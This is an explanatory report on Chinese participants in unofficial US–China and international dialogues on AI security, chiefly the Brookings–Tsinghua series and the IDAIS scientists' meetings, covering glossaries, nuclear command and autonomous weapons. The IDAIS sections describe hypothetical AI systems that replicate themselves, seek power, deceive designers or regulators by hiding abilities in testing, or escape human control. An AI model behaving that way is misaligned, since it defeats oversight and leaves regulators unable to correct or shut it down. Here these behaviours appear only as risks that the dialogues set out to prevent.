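# Chinese participants in unofficial US–China and international dialogues on AI security

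## How unofficial dialogues work and who takes part from China

Since 2019, Chinese former officials, scholars and computer scientists have met foreign counterparts in unofficial talks about the dangers of artificial intelligence. They discuss weapons that choose their own targets, AI in the command of nuclear forces, the use of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. One prominent series is the US–China dialogue on AI and national security, which the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have held since October 2019. Another is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in October 2023 and bring together AI scientists from China and abroad. Official talks have been rarer. The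 US and Chinese governments met once on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, and did not agree to resume talks until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

### Official, mixed and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are official talks between governments. Track 1.5 talks bring together private experts and serving officials, who attend in an unofficial capacity. Track II talks are between scholars, scientists and former officials who do not represent their governments, with no serving officials present. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) uses the same categories and notes that neither Track 1.5 nor Track II talks carry the same weight as official ones.

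Only Track I talks can commit a state to anything, but they depend on the wider relationship. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side at the 2024 Geneva meeting, with support from the technology agencies, and Beijing seems to have treated the talks largely as another way to stabilize relations. The National Security Council and the State Department led the US side, which came to discuss national security and AI governance.

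Track 1.5 dialogues let officials go beyond their talking points. Officials can test a policy idea on the other side before anyone has to defend it in public, and they can keep talking through these dialogues if official talks break down. The third China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue took place in Beijing in August 2026 with AI on its agenda. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), a summary of a state television report, lists government agencies, local authorities and think tanks on the Chinese side and the Asia Society among the American participants.

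Track II dialogues leave out officials so that participants can talk more frankly. Participants usually know their government's position but do not have to defend it. In *Track Two Diplomacy*, the conflict-resolution scholar Joseph Montville traces the term to a magazine article he co-wrote in 1981 and repeats his later warning that Track II is no substitute for relations between governments. It is meant to explore possible solutions out of public view, without formal bargaining. Montville uses the 1993 Oslo Accords to illustrate both its power and its limits. Unofficial contacts begun by a Norwegian scholar led to an agreement between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, but the negotiators' trust in one another was hard to pass on to leaders and publics.

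Researchers have tried to sort AI topics by track. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* leaves national security matters, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and keeping those capabilities from non-state actors, to governments. It gives Track II the newer and less settled approaches to safety. Chinese participants see the division in much the same way. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from CISS, describes Track II as a supplementary channel in which scholars and retired officers can keep discussing risk and crisis decisions. One of the essays suggests that Track II discuss which strategic systems, besides nuclear weapons, should always stay under human control, a question officials are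 not ready for.

### Inside a Track II meeting

Privacy is the basic rule of these dialogues. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, and John Allen, a retired American general, helped lead the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue in its first years. In *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, Fu and Allen (2020) publicly described the first three meetings more than a year after the series began. Until then, the two teams had agreed to keep the discussions and findings confidential. Allen added that the points of agreement reflected the experts' views, not necessarily those of their governments.

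Participants in unofficial dialogues have no mandate to negotiate, so they cannot make concessions. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part on the American side, said in the Brookings Institution's podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that the format appeals to governments because experts can test where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability" about the outcome. Officials can later adopt some of the ideas or ignore them. The same arrangement makes the meetings hard to judge from outside. They leave few documents, and most accounts come from people who attended and think the effort worthwhile.

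A separate US–China dialogue series on military AI met in Thailand in May 2024. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) draws on accounts from two American participants: Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who withheld their name. According to the unnamed official, the Chinese side preferred to start from broad principles, and the group then moved on to scenarios. In one exercise, which used the invented countries Green-Land and Blue-Land, a weapon kills a pilot from another country because its algorithm went wrong. The players soon saw that neither side would believe the other's claim of an accident without a great deal of earlier work on safety standards and transparency. The group also compared definitions, because Shanahan recalled that the two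 sides had misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until both published their definitions. It then discussed guidelines for testing such weapons and investigating accidents.

In closed-door meetings, participants can make remarks that no delegation would make on the record. The former official recalled that, in a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant proposed a safety level of 75 per cent. When the Americans balked, the participant asked, perhaps jokingly, whether the cost was one dead American.

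The experts pass on what they learn to governments mainly through personal contact. The American team met Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and planned to see them again afterwards. The former official spoke of debriefing old colleagues "over a beer", adding that "you hope the same thing happens on the Chinese side". American accounts describe how participants brief US officials, but only assume that Chinese participants brief their own government.

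The dialogues also carry risks. The same official assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans. *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds two risks specific to AI: participants may spread knowledge of how to build systems with offensive uses, or reveal what their country's systems can do.

### The two main series

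The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue first met in Beijing in October 2019, then in Munich in February 2020 and online that October. It aims to learn how each country decides on the use of AI in national security, and whether the two could agree on common limits. Fu and Allen named four organisers: CISS, Brookings, the Berggruen Institute (a think tank) and the Minderoo Foundation, the philanthropy of the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest. The Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) describes Berggruen and Minderoo as the funders and says the teams meet in neutral countries. Forrest was still involved in January 2025, when he was scheduled to give welcoming remarks at *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*, a public Brookings webinar with members of both teams. By June 2026 CISS counted 14 rounds.

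Four scientists convened the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The series aims to bring leading scientists together to reduce the risks of advanced AI. It is run by the Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit. The Forum began in 2023 as a project of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, which announced the separation in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Local partners vary by city. The IDAIS website lists the Berggruen Institute as partner for Venice in September 2024, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory for Shanghai in July 2025. The University of Oxford's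 Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the London meeting in 2026.

According to the IDAIS website, the Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. One publicly known donor is the Packard Foundation, whose *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records grants for IDAIS of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

Brookings–Tsinghua is a bilateral meeting of security specialists, who talk in private and publish selectively. IDAIS is an international meeting of scientists, with some governance experts, and it ends in a public statement. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that participants in London drafted and signed the text over three days. Chinese participants therefore take different risks in the two series. An awkward remark at a Brookings–Tsinghua session stays private, whereas an IDAIS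 signatory publicly endorses a position on what governments should do.

IDAIS does not fit the Track II label perfectly. An assistant chief executive of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government body, signed the Venice statement, and at several meetings the scientists then presented their text to officials.

### The main Chinese participants

Five of the seven people below hold posts at Tsinghua, and Fu Ying is the only one with a documented part in both series.

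| Participant | Present post | Government, company or other public role | Documented participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu Ying | Founding chair of CISS | Former vice minister of foreign affairs | Brookings–Tsinghua, as leader of the Chinese side; IDAIS Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Xiao Qian | Deputy director of CISS; vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | None documented | Brookings–Tsinghua |
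| Andrew Yao | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its College of AI | None documented | All five IDAIS meetings |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Chair professor at Tsinghua; founding dean of its Institute for AI Industry Research | Former president of Baidu, the internet company | IDAIS Oxford, Beijing, Venice, London |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua; director of the Institute for AI International Governance | Counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet; chair of the national expert committee on AI governance | IDAIS Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
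| Zhang Hongjiang | Not confirmed for 2026 | Founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute | IDAIS Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
| Zeng Yi | Director of a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (not confirmed for 2026) | Member of the United Nations advisory body on AI, 2024 | IDAIS Oxford, Beijing, Venice |

The evidence for some of these posts is stronger than for others. Tsinghua University listed Yao's and Ya-Qin Zhang's posts in June 2026. CISS gave Xiao's post in September, above *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026), the Chinese version of an article on the official talks. Fu's title comes from *Fu Ying*, a China-US Focus contributor page with articles up to September 2025, and Xue's government roles come from *Lan Xue*, an undated profile by the scientific publisher KeAi. The posts of Zhang Hongjiang and Zeng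 Yi come from the IDAIS list of participants, most of which dates from 2024. That list already names someone else, Huang Tiejun, as chairman of BAAI.

Xue is also a non-resident senior fellow at Brookings, according to the World Economic Forum's *Xue Lan*. The fellowship does not show that he took part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. CISS names Xiao, Sun Chenghao, Lu Chuanying, Qi Haotian and Dong Ting as the authors from its AI project, but not Xue.

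Some Chinese participants in Track II dialogues come from companies too. Xiao invited Fu Hongyu of the Alibaba Research Institute, along with scholars from Tongji and Fudan universities, to join Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast with people experienced in such talks.

### Concordia AI and Brian Tse

Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan and later a senior adviser to the Partnership on AI, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile for a conference in Singapore. Early on, he translated the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, into Chinese, and he has advised AI authors on publishing in China, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*, a profile at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where he is an affiliate.

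Concordia AI's best-documented work is explaining the Chinese debate to foreigners. It issued its first report on the state of AI safety in China in October 2023, and Tse shared it with other attendees at the British government's AI Safety Summit soon afterwards. Concordia updated the report in May 2024 with a survey of more than 100 slides, covering technical research, regulation, company practice and expert opinion. In September 2026, its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, was still following Chinese regulators and the prospects for official talks.

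Concordia AI has also brought Chinese and foreign experts together at forums. In December 2023 it chaired a session on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, at a forum organised by Tsinghua and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. In July 2024 it hosted its own forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with Bengio, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng Yi among the guests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng* says that Ng's job at Concordia includes managing its engagement with Track II dialogues on AI.

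The public record documents Tse and Concordia's translation, reports and forums, but does not show that they recruited the Chinese members of IDAIS. IDAIS credits its four scientific conveners and the Safe AI Forum, and its list of participants includes nobody from Concordia. Bengio and Ya-Qin Zhang had convened IDAIS nine months before they appeared at Concordia's Shanghai forum. The Safe AI Forum also had its own expertise on China, since its head, Fynn Heide, had studied Chinese AI policy at GovAI and elsewhere, according to his FAR.AI profile. Tse's affiliation with GovAI makes contact between the two men plausible, and private introductions may well have happened.

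### Other channels

In its May 2024 report, Concordia counted eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, only two of them on frontier AI.

Scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met representatives of Tsinghua and other Chinese state institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023, as the Financial Times revealed in January 2024. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* relays the report, including one participant's statement that the organisers had briefed White House, British and Chinese officials beforehand. The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reports that the Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, led the talks and that the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part.

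A broader Track II dialogue on the digital economy now also covers AI. The China-U.S. Green Fund and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations host the dialogue, which held its eighth meeting in Beijing in October 2025. Xu Lin, the fund's chairman, led a Chinese delegation that included Gong Ke, who directs an AI strategy institute under the Chinese Academy of Engineering, as well as semiconductor and trade specialists. The talks were off the record, but the two sides published their recommendations in the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). They asked for a high-level dialogue between leading laboratories and safety experts on loss of control, free of the pressures of the bilateral relationship. They also noted that the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", and does not correspond neatly to what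 Americans mean by "AI security".

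## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security

The dialogue grew out of a session on AI at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2019. Afterwards, people from Brookings asked Fu Ying whether the two institutions could start talks on AI and national security, and the first round followed in October. Xiao Qian, who was there from the start, gave this account at a Brookings Institution webinar in January 2025. Chris Meserole, who helped set up the series for Brookings, said the American side wanted the dialogue because rapid advances in AI had started talk of an arms race in both capitals, while the two governments barely communicated about the subject. The founders hoped that the two leading powers could agree on norms that other countries would then adopt, as had happened with nuclear weapons.

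### The Chinese team

Fu led the project early on, and Xiao later became its main public voice. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists 17 team members, starting with Xiao, and does not include Fu among them.

Most of the 17 are scholars of international relations, among them Sun Chenghao and Dong Ting of CISS, Qi Haotian of Peking University and Lu Chuanying, then at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. Two, Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling, are retired senior colonels who worked at the Chinese military's National Defense University. Li Qiang directs an institute of military law, and Liu Wei runs a laboratory for human-computer interaction. None is listed with an active military post, but the list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Not everyone attends every round. Xiao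 spoke of a pool of more than 20 experts who also meet among themselves.

### The first proposals, 2019–2020

The first three meetings dealt with weapons. In their 2020 article, Fu and Allen describe discussions about whether certain targets or regions should be off limits to AI weapons, and how human oversight could prevent escalation. The teams also asked whether some data should not be used for training. One worry was that an attacker could corrupt the data so that a system mistook civilian targets for military ones.

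Fu opposed the blanket ban some experts want on weapons that find and kill people by themselves. She argued that a global consensus would be hard to reach, that negotiations would drag on, and that military use of AI was "all but inevitable". She preferred to hold AI weapons to existing international law and to negotiate limits on them. Her reasons for limits were largely technical. An AI weapon may fail to confine its strike to the intended target, bad data may mislead commanders, and a machine can hardly judge whether an attack is necessary and proportionate. The Chinese team proposed grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, to clarify what role people must keep at each. Fu did not say at which level a weapon should become illegal.

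The two teams agreed that AI weapons must respect the rules of distinction (attackers must tell military targets from civilian ones) and proportionality (attacks must not cause excessive harm to civilians). They also agreed on "appropriate" human oversight but did not settle what that meant.

At a panel before the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Fu said that worsening relations between China and the United States were getting in the way of joint work on AI risks. She also defended open-source models, which anyone can download and inspect, arguing that this lets more people find and fix their faults. Yoshua Bengio, on the same panel, objected that criminals can use such models too.

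### Memos, war games and glossaries

In the early rounds, each team circulated memos before the meeting. Meserole thought the most useful ones explained how AI systems fail. If the Americans believed that their Chinese counterparts did not understand these failures and so would not be careful, they had a reason to cut corners themselves, and the memos weakened that reason.

Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, wrote war games for the dialogue. She designed the scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, and when the group met in person, Chinese and American experts played on the same team. Sometimes the Chinese side wrote the scenarios instead, and Schneider found that the differences between the two sides' choices showed what each feared most. Lu recalled that almost everyone kept returning to the need for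 human control.

The teams repeatedly had difficulty with terminology. By February 2023 CISS had proposed 64 terms for a glossary and Brookings 42, and the experts had agreed on a joint interpretation of 25. Xiao said they were encouraged by the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2022, after ten years of difficult talks. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams chose to write parallel glossaries, in which each side explains its own usage, and published the first ones in August 2024. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, they moved on to terms about risk. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), they exchanged 20 terms and each side defined nine of them.

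This work matters because the two sides treat terms such as "autonomous weapon" differently. In the Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American experts use the Pentagon's definition. In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese experts give no comparable one-sentence definition. They follow a 2022 Chinese government paper that divides autonomous weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones and would prohibit only the unacceptable ones.

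| Feature | American definition of an autonomous weapon | Chinese definition of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator | No person intervenes at any point in the mission |
| Stopping it | It counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it | Nobody can stop it once it is active |
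| Further conditions | None | It is lethal, kills regardless of circumstances and targets, and learns in ways people cannot predict |

A drone that circles over a battlefield and picks out and attacks tanks by itself is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, even if an operator can call it off. It does not meet the Chinese definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, because the operator can stop it and it attacks only tanks. If both governments promised to give up "autonomous weapons", and the Chinese negotiators understood this to mean only the unacceptable kind, the Americans would think that China had renounced such drones. If China then deployed them, the US government would accuse it of breaking its promise, and the Chinese government would consider the accusation false. The Chinese category is also so narrow that an army would give up very little by accepting a ban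 on it.

The two sides also define "meaningful human control" differently. The Chinese experts, who note that it is not an official military term, take it to mean that a person confirms the critical steps, such as verifying the target and launching the strike. The Americans also require that operators be properly trained and have enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful. An operator who confirmed every step without knowing what the target was would satisfy the Chinese wording but not the American one.

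Dong, who joined the terminology group in 2023, said its purpose was to find out why the two sides define terms differently, as well as to agree on wording. Definitions can also serve national interests. A Tsinghua CISS commentary describes the assessment of AI risk as "strategic gamesmanship" and argues that the American emphasis on existential risk from frontier models makes US companies essential partners in controlling that risk.

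### The joint paper on military AI

Four members of the two teams later wrote about crises involving AI. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson of the American team sets out a model, and Colin Kahl, Sun and Xiao respond to it. In her model, a crisis starts with a technical failure or a government's decision to use an AI system in a dangerous way. The system's action does damage, and the injured state responds, perhaps with AI weapons that can also fail. Sisson suggests three ways to decide which causes to tackle first. Governments could multiply each crisis's probability by its seriousness, count the scenarios they can foresee, or begin with the technology closest to deployment. She concedes that there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities.

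Sun would start with systems close to deployment while monitoring newer ones. He wants a person to approve AI decisions, or be able to override them, in nuclear command and in choosing targets for lethal attacks, but would allow more autonomy in logistics and some surveillance. He also warns that the human role in many systems is little more than formal approval. Because some missiles, bombers and satellites serve both nuclear and conventional roles, separating the two kinds of system would not solve the problem. Sun therefore wants crisis channels to include technical means of telling a malfunction from an attack.

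Xiao explains the rivalry as a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Washington says its export controls protect national security, while Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold back China's development. She proposes that each country name the sensitive areas in which it cannot cooperate, stop adding to them, and cooperate on less sensitive matters such as safety principles and good practice.

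Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense who leads the American team, argues that arms control is difficult when inspectors cannot tell military from civilian uses. The same AI software may run on military and civilian networks, and a drone with AI can look just like one without it. Inspections close enough to tell the difference could expose military secrets. Kahl therefore suggests more modest steps, such as advance notice of drone swarm exercises and a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems.

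### What the Chinese authors argued in 2026

The CISS report of June 2026, in which Xiao and colleagues write in their own names, followed the agreement in Beijing to resume official talks. Xiao's essay, written before Trump's visit, warns mainly that AI makes sophisticated cyberattacks easier and could give small groups biological capabilities that once required a state laboratory. She also fears that a government might mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack, especially as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand. According to *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's newsletter, she called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and preferred work on specific shared risks, including exchanges on safety testing and parallel exercises.

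Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic. He thinks both countries should weigh the possible benefits of AI in these systems as well as the risks, and he notes that secrecy and the difficulty of verification hold back deeper agreement. He proposes instead that they break nuclear operations down into individual steps of deployment and decision, identify the risk at each, and agree on what AI must not do. Qi's essay helps explain why this would be necessary. AI enters nuclear decisions at many points, so a rule about who makes the final decision leaves much uncovered. A commander who makes that decision may still rely on a flawed AI recommendation.

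Qi expects military competition to continue, since neither country wants to appear weak, and warns that they could "win the race but lose security". Better AI-enabled reconnaissance, for instance, might let the stronger side find the other's nuclear forces, and the weaker side might then feel pressure to use its weapons before it lost them. Qi proposes a channel for AI incidents with the narrow task of establishing whether a dangerous anomaly is real and whether it is spreading. Before discussing blame, the two sides would exchange a few facts, including the time of the incident, the sector affected, any signs of faked data and the steps taken to contain it.

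Dong applies similar reasoning to faked videos, which can worsen a crisis long before experts have checked them. Dong wants the two governments to have a few hours to consult before either responds politically.

The Chinese authors differ in what they expect from AI. At the 2025 webinar, Lu doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human abilities in every area. Xiao replied that some Chinese scientists firmly believe it is coming and that the debate in China is fierce.

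### From Geneva to the Xi–Biden statement

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to open official talks on AI, which led to the Geneva meeting of May 2024. Shortly before that meeting, the Brookings Institution wrote that the two teams had worked discreetly, in part to help the governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. An essay in China-US Focus goes further and credits Track II dialogues with laying "an important foundation" for official ones. Neither text identifies a decision that an official made because of the dialogue. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, calls the outcomes of the official talks "modest" and identifies the nuclear agreement of November 2024 as the main advance.

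The teams' agreement on nuclear weapons is the dialogue result most likely to have had a real effect. In April 2024 Brookings reported a common understanding between the teams that humans must control, and answer for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over that decision. Kahl said the teams were "proud" that the presidents had endorsed the principle. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the dialogue, made a stronger claim, attributing the progress to the glossary.

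The order of events fits these claims but does not prove them. The United States had already committed to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so Washington did not need the dialogue to discover the principle. Beijing's agreement to a joint statement still needs explaining. The experts may have shown Chinese officials that the wording was safe to accept, but neither Kahl nor Forrest described how the idea reached Xi's advisers from the meetings. CISS says it carries out research for the Chinese foreign ministry and other ministries, so it had a way to pass on the idea, though this does not show that it did.

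### The official AI dialogue of 2026

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange of the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" *by* November 2026, while China's State Council promised the next exchange of the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" *in* November.

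Describing the agenda on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He said that a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November, would advance the dialogue. On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the exchange as due. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Whether the exchange then took place is unconfirmed, and no decision from it is known.

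The agenda closely resembles what Xiao and Qi had asked for in June, but this may not reflect their influence. The CISS report appeared after the leaders had agreed to talk, and Americans proposed the alert system to the Chinese side. Hotlines are also an old idea, and Qi and Dong both cite the one between Washington and Moscow. A protocol that adopted Qi's list of facts to exchange would be stronger evidence of influence, because the list is more specific than anything the governments have announced.

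The glossaries define loss of control differently, so officials who used them could disagree about whether to send an alert through the channel. The American experts define it as a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system. Li Qiang's definition in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) also includes a system that fails to operate in line with human objectives. If a model pursued the wrong goal and its operators shut it down within minutes, Li's definition would cover the incident, while the American one might not.

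### The dispute over influence

Sceptics could argue that governments talk when it suits them, and that the experts then recognise their own ideas in the result. They can cite the participants' own admissions. Xiao said in 2025 that tensions between the two countries had made progress difficult and "to some degree limited", and that new sanctions made the talks harder. Schneider noted that Washington had published policies on military AI, while the American team was still waiting for comparable statements from China. Qi accepts that recognising a common danger is not enough to stop a cycle of suspicion, yet also claims that Track II dialogues have had "tangible policy impact", without giving an example.

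Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, defends the dialogue on different grounds. He says it exists to clarify what each side thinks and has shown that experts from both countries can discuss even a war between them. R. David Edelman's point about deniability supports this defence. Xiao likewise argued that scholars should do the research before governments are ready to talk.

The published record supports this more modest claim better than it supports Kahl's or Forrest's. Officials can use the glossaries and the joint paper, whether or not they have done so. Deniability also makes influence hard to trace, so the lack of documentation is weak evidence against it. Stronger evidence would have to come from the officials who prepared the Lima statement or the 2026 talks. So far, the public claims of influence come from the dialogue's participants and supporters.

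## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and their Chinese signatories

The scientists at IDAIS issued five public statements between October 2023 and April 2026. In the first, they asked governments to be ready to shut down dangerous AI systems. The latest deals mainly with criminals and terrorists who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### How a meeting runs

All four founding conveners, Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, attended the fifth meeting. Most meetings last about three days. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the scientists in Venice spent the first day discussing topics such as early-warning thresholds and ways to verify compliance, and based their statement on these discussions. On the second day, former Irish president Mary Robinson and a group of policymakers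 joined them to discuss the text. In Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists took their statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives.

More than 20 people attended the dialogue at Ditchley Park on 18–20 October 2023, but only some of them signed the statement, according to Tsinghua AIR, Ya-Qin Zhang's institute. Signatories can also take part remotely, as Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi did before signing the Venice statement, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”* (2024). A missing name may therefore mean that someone declined to sign or that they took no part.

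### Ditchley Park, October 2023: registration and shutdown

The scientists released their first statement on 31 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, published the full text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories believed that AI might threaten humanity's existence "in the coming decades".

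The signatories asked governments to require registration of every model above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. They also called for independent auditors to examine the leading developers' security and the safety of their models, and for developers to give the authorities their risk assessments and predictions of how their systems will behave.

The most drastic proposal was that if a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. The signatories said governments should work together to make this possible, but did not say what the red lines should be. The registration rule covers open-source copies, which matters because a government cannot order the shutdown of a copy it does not know about. The signatories also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research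 and development budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

### Beijing, March 2024: the five red lines

The second meeting supplied the missing list. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five lines and says that the list is not complete:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No AI system should be capable of copying or improving itself unless people explicitly approve and help. This includes building new systems of similar or greater ability.
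- **Power seeking.** No AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Assisting weapon development.** No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks.** No AI system should be capable of carrying out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable damage.
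- **Deception.** No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators, time after time, about whether it could or would cross one of the other four lines.

The ban on deception protects the other four, since regulators cannot enforce a limit on a system that hides its abilities during testing. Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" leave the exact limits undefined. The signatories wanted researchers to turn the limits into practical tests before any system came close to exceeding them, and wanted developers to have to show that their systems would not exceed them.

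They also proposed a means of enforcement. Each country would register powerful models and large training runs and adopt common requirements, and international auditors would check its rules. Countries that failed the audit would lose access to global markets. This was a considerable demand for Fu, a former vice minister, and Xue, a counsellor of the State Council, to endorse, because the auditors would judge China's rules too.

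#### BAAI and its guests

BAAI, the Beijing research institute, co-hosted the meeting with the Safe AI Forum on 10–11 March 2024 at a hotel by the Summer Palace. The organisers do not explain in their accounts why they chose BAAI. The most likely link is Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, who had signed the Ditchley Park statement and was a visiting professor at Ya-Qin Zhang's institute.

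FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) lists Zhang Hongjiang and Huang Tiejun, then BAAI's chairman, among the computer scientists who worked with governance experts such as Xue and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto. Zhang and Huang both signed the resulting statement, as did BAAI's director, Wang Zhongyuan. There is no account of who wrote which part.

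Chinese business was better represented than at any other IDAIS meeting. The signatories included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok; Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI; and the investor Tian Suning. On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, who is not listed as a signatory. FAR.AI reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement but does not name them.

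### Venice, September 2024: how to check

In Venice the scientists turned to the institutions that would have to enforce such limits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks states to treat AI safety as an area for cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities. It contains three proposals:

- **Emergency preparedness agreements and institutions.** National safety authorities would meet in a new international body. They would commit to registering models, reporting incidents, setting warning triggers and preparing plans for a serious accident.
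- **A safety assurance framework.** Developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a system will not cross red lines such as those agreed in Beijing.
- **Independent global research on safety and verification.** Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for methods of checking whether a developer's safety claims are true, and eventually another state's.

The second proposal has the most detail. Suppose a company tests a new model and finds it can complete most of the steps needed to copy itself to another server. The model has passed an early-warning threshold, though it has not crossed the Beijing line. Limited testing is no longer enough, so the company must submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. The government could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the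 company trains the model further or releases it. After release, automatic checks would shut the model down if someone used it in conditions the safety case did not cover.

The Venice signatories dropped the demand for a third of research budgets. They asked instead for international funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development.

### Shanghai, July 2025: deception and human control

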